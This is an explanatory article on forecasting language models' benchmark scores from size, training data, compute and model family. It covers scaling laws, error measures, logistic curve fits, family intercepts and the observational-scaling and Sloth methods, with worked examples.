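# Predicting a language model's benchmark score from its size and family

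## What is being predicted, and from what information?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers compare language models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Running a large model on many benchmarks is expensive, and training one just to learn its score costs far more. Researchers therefore build statistical models that estimate the score beforehand from the language model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, and the developer's series it belongs to. They usually call such a statistical model a *predictor* to distinguish it from the language model.

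An estimated score can help someone choose a model size that is good enough for a job. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a study of the benchmark collection BIG-bench, proposes this use for ordinary users. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) addresses the needs of developers who want to know what a large model would score before paying to train it. Evaluators can run a few tests and estimate the scores on the rest. A score far from its estimate is worth checking, because the training recipe may be unusually good or the test questions may have leaked into the training text.

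### The facts about the model

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, N, so a "70B" model has 70 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. D is the number of training tokens.

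Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so for a training text of D tokens, C ≈ 6 × N × D. This estimate holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using their full parameter count as N overstates the compute.

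N alone can mislead badly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two models trained with nearly the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is about 5 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored higher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning many academic subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. A predictor using only N would have wrongly ranked Gopher higher.

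The ratio of training tokens to parameters has risen a lot since then. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher and 20 for Chinchilla. A ratio of roughly 20 gives the best result for a fixed training budget, but developers now deliberately train small models far past it because small models are cheap to run afterwards. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is more than Gopher took, although Gopher is 35 times larger.

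A model family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2, is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data and training recipe and differ mainly in size. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats the family as a stand-in for shared features that nobody outside the developer observes directly.

A base model is one that has only been pretrained. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering, which produces a post-trained model. This further training can change scores a lot without changing N. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, and Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to reasoning training, without much more training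 compute. For this reason, Maia Polo and colleagues treat base and instruction-tuned versions as separate families, which raises the number of families in their data from 30 to 53.

### The score

A benchmark score is normally the average correctness over all the questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. What counts as correct depends on the scoring rule. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes two common rules for multiple-choice questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, the testing software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. Under generation with exact match, the model writes a reply, and the software extracts an answer from it and checks it against the key. Log-likelihood scoring became standard for base models because they could not always answer in a clean format. The same model can score differently under the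 two rules, so a predicted score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule it assumes.

The chance level is the score expected from guessing. It is 0.25 for four-option questions, and analysts treat it as 0 for open-ended ones. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses at the rest, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75*k*. A score of 0.30 therefore corresponds to knowing about 7% of the answers, whereas on an open-ended test it would correspond to knowing 30%.

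### A predictable loss is not yet a predictable score

The best-known predictions from size are of the *loss*, not of a benchmark score. The model gives a probability to each token in a text before seeing it, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69, and one given a probability of one tenth contributes 2.3. Perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist favours in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), expresses the same information on another scale.

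Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. They found that with ample text and training time, loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, N. It is proportional to N^−0.076, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. At a fixed N, the shape of the network had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

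Hoffmann and colleagues brought in the amount of text, fitting a formula to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor of text would still have, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having finitely many parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. The fit sets the values of E, A, B, α and β.

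These scaling laws have limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, the errors grew with the gap in compute. Trends over time can also change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models measured on one fixed set of code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Predictions made by extending the earlier trend would have been far off, but this doesn't test the formula, because the series tracks loss against release date rather than N and D.

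Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not determine its benchmark score. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a benchmark may draw on only a small part of it. The scoring rule can also hide improvements in loss. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while a wrong option stays at 0.35, the loss on that question improves but the model still scores zero on it. With enough questions like this, the score stays flat while the loss falls, and then the score jumps.

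Post-training further widens the gap between pretraining loss and benchmark performance. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In Anthropic's figures, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) adds GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss than either (about 0.876, against 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 137, below o3. These scores are from a general index, so they cannot show how large the gap would be on any single benchmark.

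### What the predictor has to go on

Work on predicting scores directly is older than these scaling laws. In 2008 Birch and colleagues used linear regression to relate the performance of machine-translation systems to features of the languages and data involved. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020), Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues collected the results of finished experiments in nine language-processing tasks, including translation and grammatical parsing. They described each experiment by features such as the amount of training data, the average sentence length and the distance between the languages involved. Their predictor, NLPerf, used decision trees fitted to these features to estimate the missing entries in a partly filled table of results without anyone training or testing the model concerned. Its inputs did not include parameter count, and where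 an experiment could involve several models, it identified each model only by a label. Ye and colleagues later included family and parameter count as inputs.

Papers since then have used the word "prediction" for problems of quite unequal difficulty. Four situations are worth keeping apart.

| Situation | What the predictor can use | From size and family alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has trained the model yet | Planned N and D, and the intended family | Yes |
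| The model exists, but nobody has tested it | Actual N and D, and the family | Yes |
| Smaller members of its family have scores | N and D, plus those relatives' scores | Yes |
| The model itself has scores on other benchmarks | All of the above, plus its own results | No |

The prediction can use scores from smaller models in the same family, but not any result from the model whose score is being predicted. If no model in the family has been tested, the family name doesn't help, and the predictor has to rely on size. A developer planning a 70-billion-parameter model will often have already tested an 8-billion-parameter one from the same series.

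Maia Polo and colleagues make a similar distinction between *Sloth* and two earlier papers. Owen's 2024 predictor uses compute but no family information, so it applies to any model but is less accurate. Ruan and colleagues, also in 2024, included the family, but they took large models that had already been trained and tested on some benchmarks and predicted their scores on others. *Sloth* is for a developer who has scores for small models and wants to estimate a larger model's score before training it.

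In one NLPerf experiment, Xia and colleagues tested how much a system's own results help predict its other scores. They treated each of 25 parsing systems in turn as new and gave the predictor between zero and five of that system's results. The baseline was the other systems' average score on each dataset. With no results from the new system, NLPerf was more accurate than the baseline for the four best systems and less accurate for the four worst. A single known result improved the estimates for almost every system they examined. An error figure from a study that allows such results therefore should not be compared directly with one from a study that does not.

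### Measuring the error

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and actual scores. If a predictor is off by 0.05 on each of four models, its MAE is 0.05. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large misses extra weight. Errors of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.17 also have an MAE of 0.05, but their RMSE is 0.085. RMSE is never smaller than MAE on the same predictions, so readers cannot directly compare one paper's MAE with another's RMSE.

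Neither number takes account of how much the scores varied in the first place. R² does:

R² = 1 − (RMSE / standard deviation of the actual scores)²

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. If scores run from near chance to near perfect, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, an RMSE of 0.05 gives an R² of 1 − (0.05/0.22)², or about 0.95. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the same RMSE gives an R² of 0, which is no better than guessing the mean every time. On new data, R² can be negative. Ye and colleagues warn that a low RMSE on a task may only mean that scores there barely change from one setting to another, and that R² values for different groups of results are not directly comparable because their denominators differ.

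Rank correlation measures whether a predictor puts models in the right order, regardless of the size of its errors. Kendall's version is the number of pairs of models the predictor orders correctly, minus the number it reverses, divided by the total number of pairs. A predictor that is 0.10 too high for every model still gets a perfect 1. Rank correlation is therefore a suitable measure when the predictions will be used to choose between models, but not when they will be used to decide whether a model will reach a required score.

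Whichever error measure is used, the result should be compared with a simple baseline. For MAE, the natural baseline is to predict the median score for every model, since no other constant gives a lower MAE (for RMSE it is the mean). Suppose twenty small models all score between 0.23 and 0.27 on a four-option benchmark. Predicting 0.25 for each of them is off by at most 0.02, so a predictor with an MAE of 0.03 does worse than this constant prediction, even though its error looks small.

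A predictor can look better than it is when compared with a weak baseline. In NLPerf's parsing experiments, on a scale of 0 to 100, predicting the mean gave an RMSE of 17.69 and NLPerf gave 3.54, which is 80% lower. But averaging the other systems' scores on the same dataset gave 4.96, and NLPerf's error was 29% lower than that. Most of the improvement over predicting the mean therefore came from knowing which datasets were hard. Xia and colleagues also used people as a baseline, asking ten published machine-translation researchers to predict translation scores after showing them past results. The researchers' RMSE was 7.29 and NLPerf's was 6.04.

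Those figures come from hiding entries at random, which leaves many similar experiments in the fitting data. When Xia and colleagues varied the amount of training data for two language pairs, the RMSE was 1.83 for Turkish to English and 9.97 for Portuguese to English, whose true scores were higher than almost any in the fitting data. They also tried a dataset for translating Mapudungun, an indigenous language of Chile and Argentina, into Spanish. Its sentences were much shorter on average than those in the fitting data, and the predictions were poor.

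## How is a score estimated from size alone?

The simplest predictor ignores which family a model belongs to. It takes one number, the training compute C, and fits a single curve to the scores of all the models in the data:

score = g + (1 − g) × S(a + b log₁₀ C)

Owen's 2024 predictor has essentially this form. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from the same S-shaped curve relating score to log compute, but with a separate a and b for each family.

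Here g is the chance level and S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. S(−2) is 0.12, S(0) is 0.5 and S(2) is 0.88. The sum in the brackets rises by b when compute grows tenfold, and changing a shifts the whole curve left or right. With g = 0.25 the formula matches the guessing formula 0.25 + 0.75*k*, so the curve in effect predicts *k*, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing.

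The curve needs a floor because weak models still get some answers right by guessing. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, gives scores of 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% for three smaller versions of GPT-3 and 43.9% for the largest. A straight line through the three smaller models would be almost flat and would miss the largest by about 18 points. The curve also needs a ceiling because no score can exceed 1, and errors in the answer key can make the real ceiling lower. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which concerns reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, treats the ceiling as another parameter to estimate.

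*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) follows Owen in trying a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, as an alternative to the S-curve. If a benchmark's questions vary widely in difficulty, its curve of score against size may hardly look S-shaped. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li models accuracy on each tier as an S-curve with its midpoint at a different model size, and the average of the seven curves is close to a straight line over a wide range of sizes.

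### Fitting the curve

Fitting the curve means choosing a and b separately for each benchmark so that the curve passes as close as possible to the known scores. Cai and colleagues fix g at the chance level, while others estimate it along with a and b.

Papers differ in how they measure the curve's distance from the observed scores. Maia Polo and colleagues minimise the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one odd model cannot shift the curve much. Cai and colleagues treat each score as a random draw whose average lies on the curve, and pick the coefficients that make the observed scores most probable. They assume that scores scatter less as the average approaches 1. Both papers fit more complex predictors than this one, but either method also works here.

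A third method is to rearrange the formula so that the right-hand side is a straight line:

ln((score − g) / (1 − score)) = a + b log₁₀ C

Ordinary linear regression then gives a and b. The left-hand side is undefined for a score at or below chance, so an analyst would have to drop or adjust the GPT-3 version that scored 24.9%. With g = 0, the left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson ran a regression of this kind in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With release period and developer held constant, ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 30% to about 49%.

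### A worked example

For example, a four-option benchmark has g = 0.25, and we can use invented coefficients such that a + b log₁₀ C = 1.2 × (log₁₀ C − 23). At 10²³ FLOP, this sum is 0 and S is 0.5, so the predicted score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63. The predicted score is about 0.42 at 10²² FLOP and 0.83 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Now suppose the fit gets the slope wrong, at 1.5 instead of 1.2. The curve still passes exactly through the score of a model with a tenth of the planned compute, so the sum is 0.3 too high at the planned size. The damage depends on where on the curve the planned model sits:

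| Planned compute (FLOP) | True score | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| 10²² | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.043 |
| 10²³ | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.056 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.037 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The same mistake in the slope makes the predicted score wrong by about eight times as much in the middle of the range as near the floor. If the planned model has a hundred times the compute of the tested one, the error in the middle roughly doubles, to 0.11. A predictor tested mostly on benchmarks where models score near chance or near perfect will therefore look accurate even if its slope is wrong.

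It is also hard to estimate the curve's slope from small models, because their scores are near the floor. At a score of 0.27, curves with slopes of 1.2 and 1.5 differ by only 0.007, while luck alone moves a score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about 0.014 in either direction. The difference only shows up once larger models reach the steep part of the curve.

### Why compute and not parameter count?

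Parameter count is easier to find than compute, and within some families it works just as well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. When D is the same for every model, C is proportional to N, so log C equals log N plus a constant, which a can absorb.

Size alone is an unreliable predictor across families because the number of training tokens, D, varies so much. The GPT-3 paper gives the training compute of its largest model as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an 8-billion-parameter model and a training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses those figures to estimate 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the 8B Llama. GPT-3 therefore has 22 times as many parameters as the 8B Llama but used less than half the compute. The Llama model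 also scores far higher on MMLU, with 69.4% after post-training against GPT-3's 43.9%.

Compute predicts the order of these two models correctly, but it doesn't explain much of the gap between their scores. On the invented curve above, the difference in compute accounts for about 7 points of the actual 25-point gap. The rest must come from other things that changed between 2020 and 2024, including post-training.

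Tests of obscure facts are an exception. On Li's questions, parameter count alone predicted scores with an R² of 0.91 across 93 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from 19 developers, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li's explanation is that storing a fact, such as the founding year of a minor university, takes parameters, whereas better training can improve reasoning without adding any.

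The 0.91 is probably somewhat inflated. Li left out models that refused too often or that post-training had damaged. Li also dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered and a larger one missed, which builds some of the correlation with size into the test. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran an earlier version of the analysis and got values between 0.78 and 0.92, depending on the scoring choices. They still found the link to size and the lack of improvement over time.

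### Total or active parameters?

Many recent models have two parameter counts, the total and the number used for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 128 experts per layer, 8 of which process each token. It uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 75 such models released up to October 2026, which use between 2.9% and about 21% of their parameters per token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion.

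Compute should be estimated from the active parameter count, since idle experts do no arithmetic. *ÜberWeb* does this for Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion and 17 trillion training tokens, and gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count instead would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and raise the predicted score on the invented curve from 0.85 to 0.97.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameter count isn't necessarily the best predictor of scores, because idle experts still hold what they learned from other tokens. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that small models with active parameters fixed at 50, 80 or 110 million generally performed better as their total parameters grew. The Qwen developers found much the same at full scale. Their mixture-of-experts base models matched dense models trained on the same data while using only a fifth as many active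 parameters. By that ratio, a model with 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion would perform like a dense model of about 15 billion, which is well above its active count and well below its total.

Whether total or active parameters predict a score better seems to depend on the benchmark. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the network width, the number of experts (8 to 256) and the number active per token (2 to 16). Scores rose steadily with more experts on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding experts helped only up to a point, after which scores could fall even though the training loss kept improving. Models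 with more active parameters did better on GSM8K, and neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answering time removed the pattern.

I would not expect the fall itself to carry over to every large model.

Mathematics scores were best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all parameters. Adding experts without adding training text pushes the ratio below that. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter.

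Li compared 41 released mixture-of-experts models instead of experimental ones. Total parameters gave an R² of 0.67 on the obscure facts, and active parameters gave 0.41. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that part of this gap is an artifact, because most of the active counts fall between 10 and 40 billion, and an input that barely varies cannot explain much variation. When they compared errors in the model size inferred from the score, total parameters still did better, but by a smaller margin, with a typical error of a factor of 1.49 against 1.69 for active parameters. Artificial Analysis (2025) likewise found that larger models tend to be more accurate on factual questions, though not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B beat larger Kimi K2 models on a reliability index because it gave fewer confident wrong answers.

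Total parameters are the better input for predicting scores on factual recall benchmarks, while active parameters and the amount of training text matter more for mathematics and other reasoning. Neither parameter count is enough to compare models from different families. In the Qwen report's own tests of base models, DeepSeek-V3 scores 59.8% on MMLU-Pro and the largest Qwen3 scores 68.2%, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters (671 billion) and more active parameters (37 billion).

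Even the total parameter count can be ambiguous. Raschka's figure of 552 billion for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash leaves out 196 billion parameters in a separate memory component, so two datasets may list different sizes for the same model.

### What the single curve assumes

Putting only C into the formula assumes that N and D matter only through their product. This can cause large errors, as it does for Gopher and Chinchilla. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives training compute figures for the two that differ by only 3%, so the invented curve would put their scores about 0.3 points apart, but the real gap on MMLU is more than 7 points. Gopher was much too large for its training text. One of the methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used gives 7.1 trillion tokens as the best amount for 280 billion parameters, over 20 times what Gopher had. The assumption causes smaller errors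 when all the models in the data have similar ratios of tokens to parameters. Small models trained far past the efficient ratio, like the 8B Llama, should score somewhat lower than a curve fitted to balanced models predicts, other things being equal.

Using the same a and b for every family also assumes that all families turn compute into ability equally well. Mertens and colleagues estimated how much effective compute each developer's models got from each FLOP, relative to small developers' models from the same period. DeepSeek's factor was 2.3 and Microsoft's was about 60. At their slope, a factor of 60 is the difference between a score of 50% and one of about 80%, but the single curve would predict the same score in both cases. Efficiency across the field also rose by a factor of 7.5 between the earliest and latest models in their data, so a curve fitted to old models will tend to underestimate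 the scores of new ones.

In their full sample, compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores. Within individual model families, Ruan and colleagues found that log compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in a general ability measure built from several benchmarks. The two figures come from different models and measures, but they suggest that most of the scatter around a single curve comes from differences in how developers train their models, rather than from an error in the curve's shape.

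The single curve is still the only option when nobody has tested any model in the family, as with a new developer's first model. It needs N and D, so it can't be used for a model whose developer discloses neither. Its errors can also be large even where the fit looks excellent. On a benchmark where size alone has an R² of 0.91, Li's 90% range for a model's size, inferred from its score, runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. That range corresponds to about 8 points either way in the score.

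## How does knowing the model family change the estimate?

The single curve gives the same estimate to every model trained with the same compute. If one small member of a family already has a score, the predictor can move the whole curve up or down until it passes through that score, and then read off the estimate for a larger member. The size of the move is the *family intercept*. It is one more term in the sum inside the S-curve:

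score = g + (1 − g) × S(a + a_f + b log₁₀ C)

Each family f has its own a_f, while the slope b is the same for all of them.

On the invented four-option benchmark, the sum was 1.2 × (log₁₀ C − 23), so a model trained with 10²² FLOP should score 0.42. Suppose a new developer trains a small model with that much compute and it scores 0.50. Subtracting the chance level of 0.25 and dividing by 0.75 gives S = 1/3, which corresponds to a sum of −0.69. The shared curve gives a sum of −1.2 for the same compute, so the family intercept is the difference, 0.51. At 10²⁴ FLOP, adding this intercept raises the sum from 1.2 to 1.71 and the estimated score from 0.83 to 0.88.

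The small model scored 8 points above the shared curve, but the estimate for the large one rises by only 6 because the curve flattens towards the ceiling. At 10²³ FLOP, where the curve is steeper, the same intercept would add 9 points. Dividing the intercept of 0.51 by the slope of 1.2 converts it to 0.42 powers of ten of compute, so models in this family perform as if they had 2.6 times their actual training compute.

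The idea comes from economics, where researchers compare firms that turn the same inputs into different amounts of output. Maia Polo and colleagues likewise interpret the intercept as a measure of how efficiently a family turns compute into performance. It combines the effects of every hidden feature that the family's members share, such as training data quality and post-training, but doesn't show how much each contributes. It would also include the effect of leaked test questions. These would raise the small model's score, and the prediction for the larger model would then include the same advantage.

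### Why not give each family its own slope?

Scores may also rise more with some training recipes than with others for each tenfold increase in compute, which would make the family's curve steeper. A predictor could fit a separate slope for every family, but there is rarely enough data to do it well. Ruan and colleagues point out that this requires two coefficients for each combination of family and benchmark, and that researchers often have only three to five models from a family to fit them with.

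If the invented benchmark has 1,000 questions, luck alone moves a score of 0.50 by about 0.016 in either direction. With the slope fixed, an error of that size in the small model's score moves the estimate at 10²⁴ FLOP by about 0.01. If the analyst instead draws the family's own curve through the scores of two small models, at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, luck in those scores moves the estimate by about 0.04. The error is larger because the curve extends two powers of ten beyond the larger model, from points only one power of ten apart, and because the smaller model scores close to chance level, where a score gives little information about the slope.

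A shared slope avoids the noise of fitting a separate slope that the data can barely determine, but it will be wrong for any family that scales differently. If the new family's true slope were 1.5, its model at 10²⁴ FLOP would score 0.93, and the estimate of 0.88 would be about 5 points too low.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues get around the shortage of models by pooling many families. Their method, observational scaling laws, uses the scores of existing models and requires no new training.

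The analysis starts with a table of 77 base models from 21 families and their scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (a programming test) and several tests of common sense. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most across the models, called the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

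The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in scores on the eight benchmarks, and the first three together account for about 97%. If the benchmarks were unrelated and their scores equally spread out, each component would account for about an eighth. The first component is close to an average of all the benchmarks, so it works as a measure of general ability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming. Other researchers had seen similar patterns. Ilić found in 2023 that one factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues found that three factors accounted for 82% of the variation on the benchmark collection HELM.

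The next step relates the components to compute. For a model in family f, component P is roughly a straight line in log compute:

P ≈ ν_f + θ_f log C

Both the intercept ν_f and the slope θ_f depend on the family. The fit is good within families, including some with unusual training data, such as the multilingual BLOOM models and the StarCoder models, which were trained mostly on code.

The last step connects the components to a new task that was not among the eight benchmarks:

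score on the new task ≈ S(α + β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + β₃P₃)

Here α and the βs are the same for every family. The hypothesis is that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the components, so two models with the same component values will do equally well on the new task, whatever their families. If this is right, we can fit one curve for the task to results from all families, which gives dozens of data points instead of three to five.

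Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the last equation on weaker models and predicting the results of stronger ones. For tasks on which small models score near chance and larger ones improve steeply, they fitted only on models weaker than Llama 2 7B. They used the same cutoff to predict how much a model gains from chain-of-thought prompting, where it writes out its reasoning, and from self-consistency, where it answers several times and the most common answer counts. For AgentBench and AgentBoard, which consist of multi-step tasks, they fitted on models weaker than GPT-3.5 and predicted GPT-4. They report accurate predictions in all three cases, and they published their fitted curves in advance so that the curves could be checked against later models. They also found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough to fit such a curve.

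Ruan and colleagues made the GPT-4 forecast without the equation linking compute to the components, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. They worked out the components from GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks instead. The target model must therefore already have scores on other benchmarks, which makes the method closer to filling gaps in a table of known scores than to forecasting from size and family. For a model that nobody has trained, an analyst would first have to predict the components from compute, which brings back the problem of finding θ_f and ν_f from a handful of models in the same family.

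### Sloth

Sloth, which Maia Polo and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is designed to predict the scores of models that haven't been trained yet. It keeps the idea that a few underlying abilities drive scores on many benchmarks, but it predicts those abilities from the model's size, training text and family. The abilities are called *latent skills* because nobody measures them directly. Sloth infers them from how scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

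The calculation has three stages. The first gives the level of each skill k for a model in family f:

skill_k = α_fk + β_k1 log N + β_k2 log D + β_k3 (log N × log D)

Each skill has three slopes β, which are the same for every family. Only the intercept α_fk depends on the family. Each family has a separate intercept for each skill, so it can be efficient at producing one skill and inefficient at another.

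The second stage combines the skills into a sum for each benchmark j:

x_j = b_j + λ_j1 skill₁ + λ_j2 skill₂ + …

The numbers λ are called loadings. A large loading means that the benchmark depends heavily on that skill, and b_j reflects how easy the benchmark is overall. The third stage turns the sum into a score in the familiar way:

score_j = g_j + (1 − g_j) × S_j(x_j)

The compute-only curve is a special case of this model. If β_k1 = β_k2 and β_k3 = 0, each skill depends on N and D only through C, because log C = log 6 + log N + log D. Sloth estimates these coefficients from the data instead of imposing that restriction. The product term lets the benefit of extra parameters depend on the amount of training text. Maia Polo and colleagues motivate this term by comparing two model families on MMLU-Pro and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench. Scores barely rise with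 size in the Pythia family, which had relatively little training text, but rise steeply in Qwen2, which had much more.

The skills also reduce how many numbers must be estimated. With 12 benchmarks, a compute curve with a separate intercept for every family on every benchmark needs 12 new numbers for each new family, while Sloth with three skills needs three. By the paper's formulas, Sloth has 228 numbers to estimate for the 53 families in the data, and the compute curve has 672. This difference matters most for a new family with one tested model. The compute curve sets each intercept from a single score, so any luck in that score carries over in full to the forecast. Sloth sets three intercepts from up to 12 scores, so some of the luck averages out.

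In the simplest version of Sloth, S_j is the logistic function. In the full version, it can be a small neural network for each benchmark, restricted so that a higher sum never gives a lower score. The network lets the curve level off earlier or more sharply than a logistic curve would. Maia Polo and colleagues found the network useful on benchmarks where larger models stop improving, such as HellaSwag and the school science test ARC for the Yi-1.5 family.

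An optimisation algorithm adjusts all the numbers together to minimise the Huber loss. The threshold is 0.01, so only errors below one point are squared. Most errors are larger, so the fit comes close to minimising the mean absolute error. The algorithm can settle on a solution that is not the best one, and the remedy is to run it from several starting points.

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, with a fixed S-curve, the data determine the skills only up to a change of axes. Mixing the skills together and adjusting the loadings to compensate gives exactly the same predicted scores. They choose the mixture whose loadings are easiest to interpret, and they call their names for the skills subjective.

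### How accurate is it?

The 12 benchmarks come from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The first version has ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Winogrande. The second has harder tests, including MMLU-Pro, advanced mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. In the main test, the predictor uses data from the other families and from only the smallest model of the family under test to predict the scores of that family's larger models.

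Maia Polo and colleagues find that Sloth often beats the alternatives, but their results vary a good deal by family, as these five show. The errors are mean absolute errors in points, averaged over the first leaderboard's six benchmarks.

| Family | Compute curve, no family information | Compute curve with family intercepts | Sloth, shared intercept | Sloth with family intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
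| Yi-1.5 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemma | 8.0 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Falcon | 9.1 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

*Both Sloth columns use three skills.*

Fitting a family intercept to one small model removed most of the simple compute curve's error for Yi-1.5 and Llama 3, and for Llama 3 the adjusted curve did better than Sloth. The intercept didn't improve the curve for Gemma or Falcon. A small model's scores are sometimes a poor basis for predicting those of larger models in its family, either because the small model scores near chance or because the family's slope differs from the shared one.

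Part of Sloth's advantage doesn't come from its skills. Maia Polo and colleagues also tested a predictor that, like the compute curve, gives every benchmark its own curve and family intercepts, but uses N and D separately. Its errors were 1.8 points for Yi-1.5, 5.2 for Qwen2, 6.9 for Gemma and 6.2 for Falcon, all within about half a point of Sloth's. Separating size from training text seems to account for most of the improvement on Qwen2. Adding skills gives about the same accuracy with far fewer fitted numbers and makes the predictor easier to interpret.

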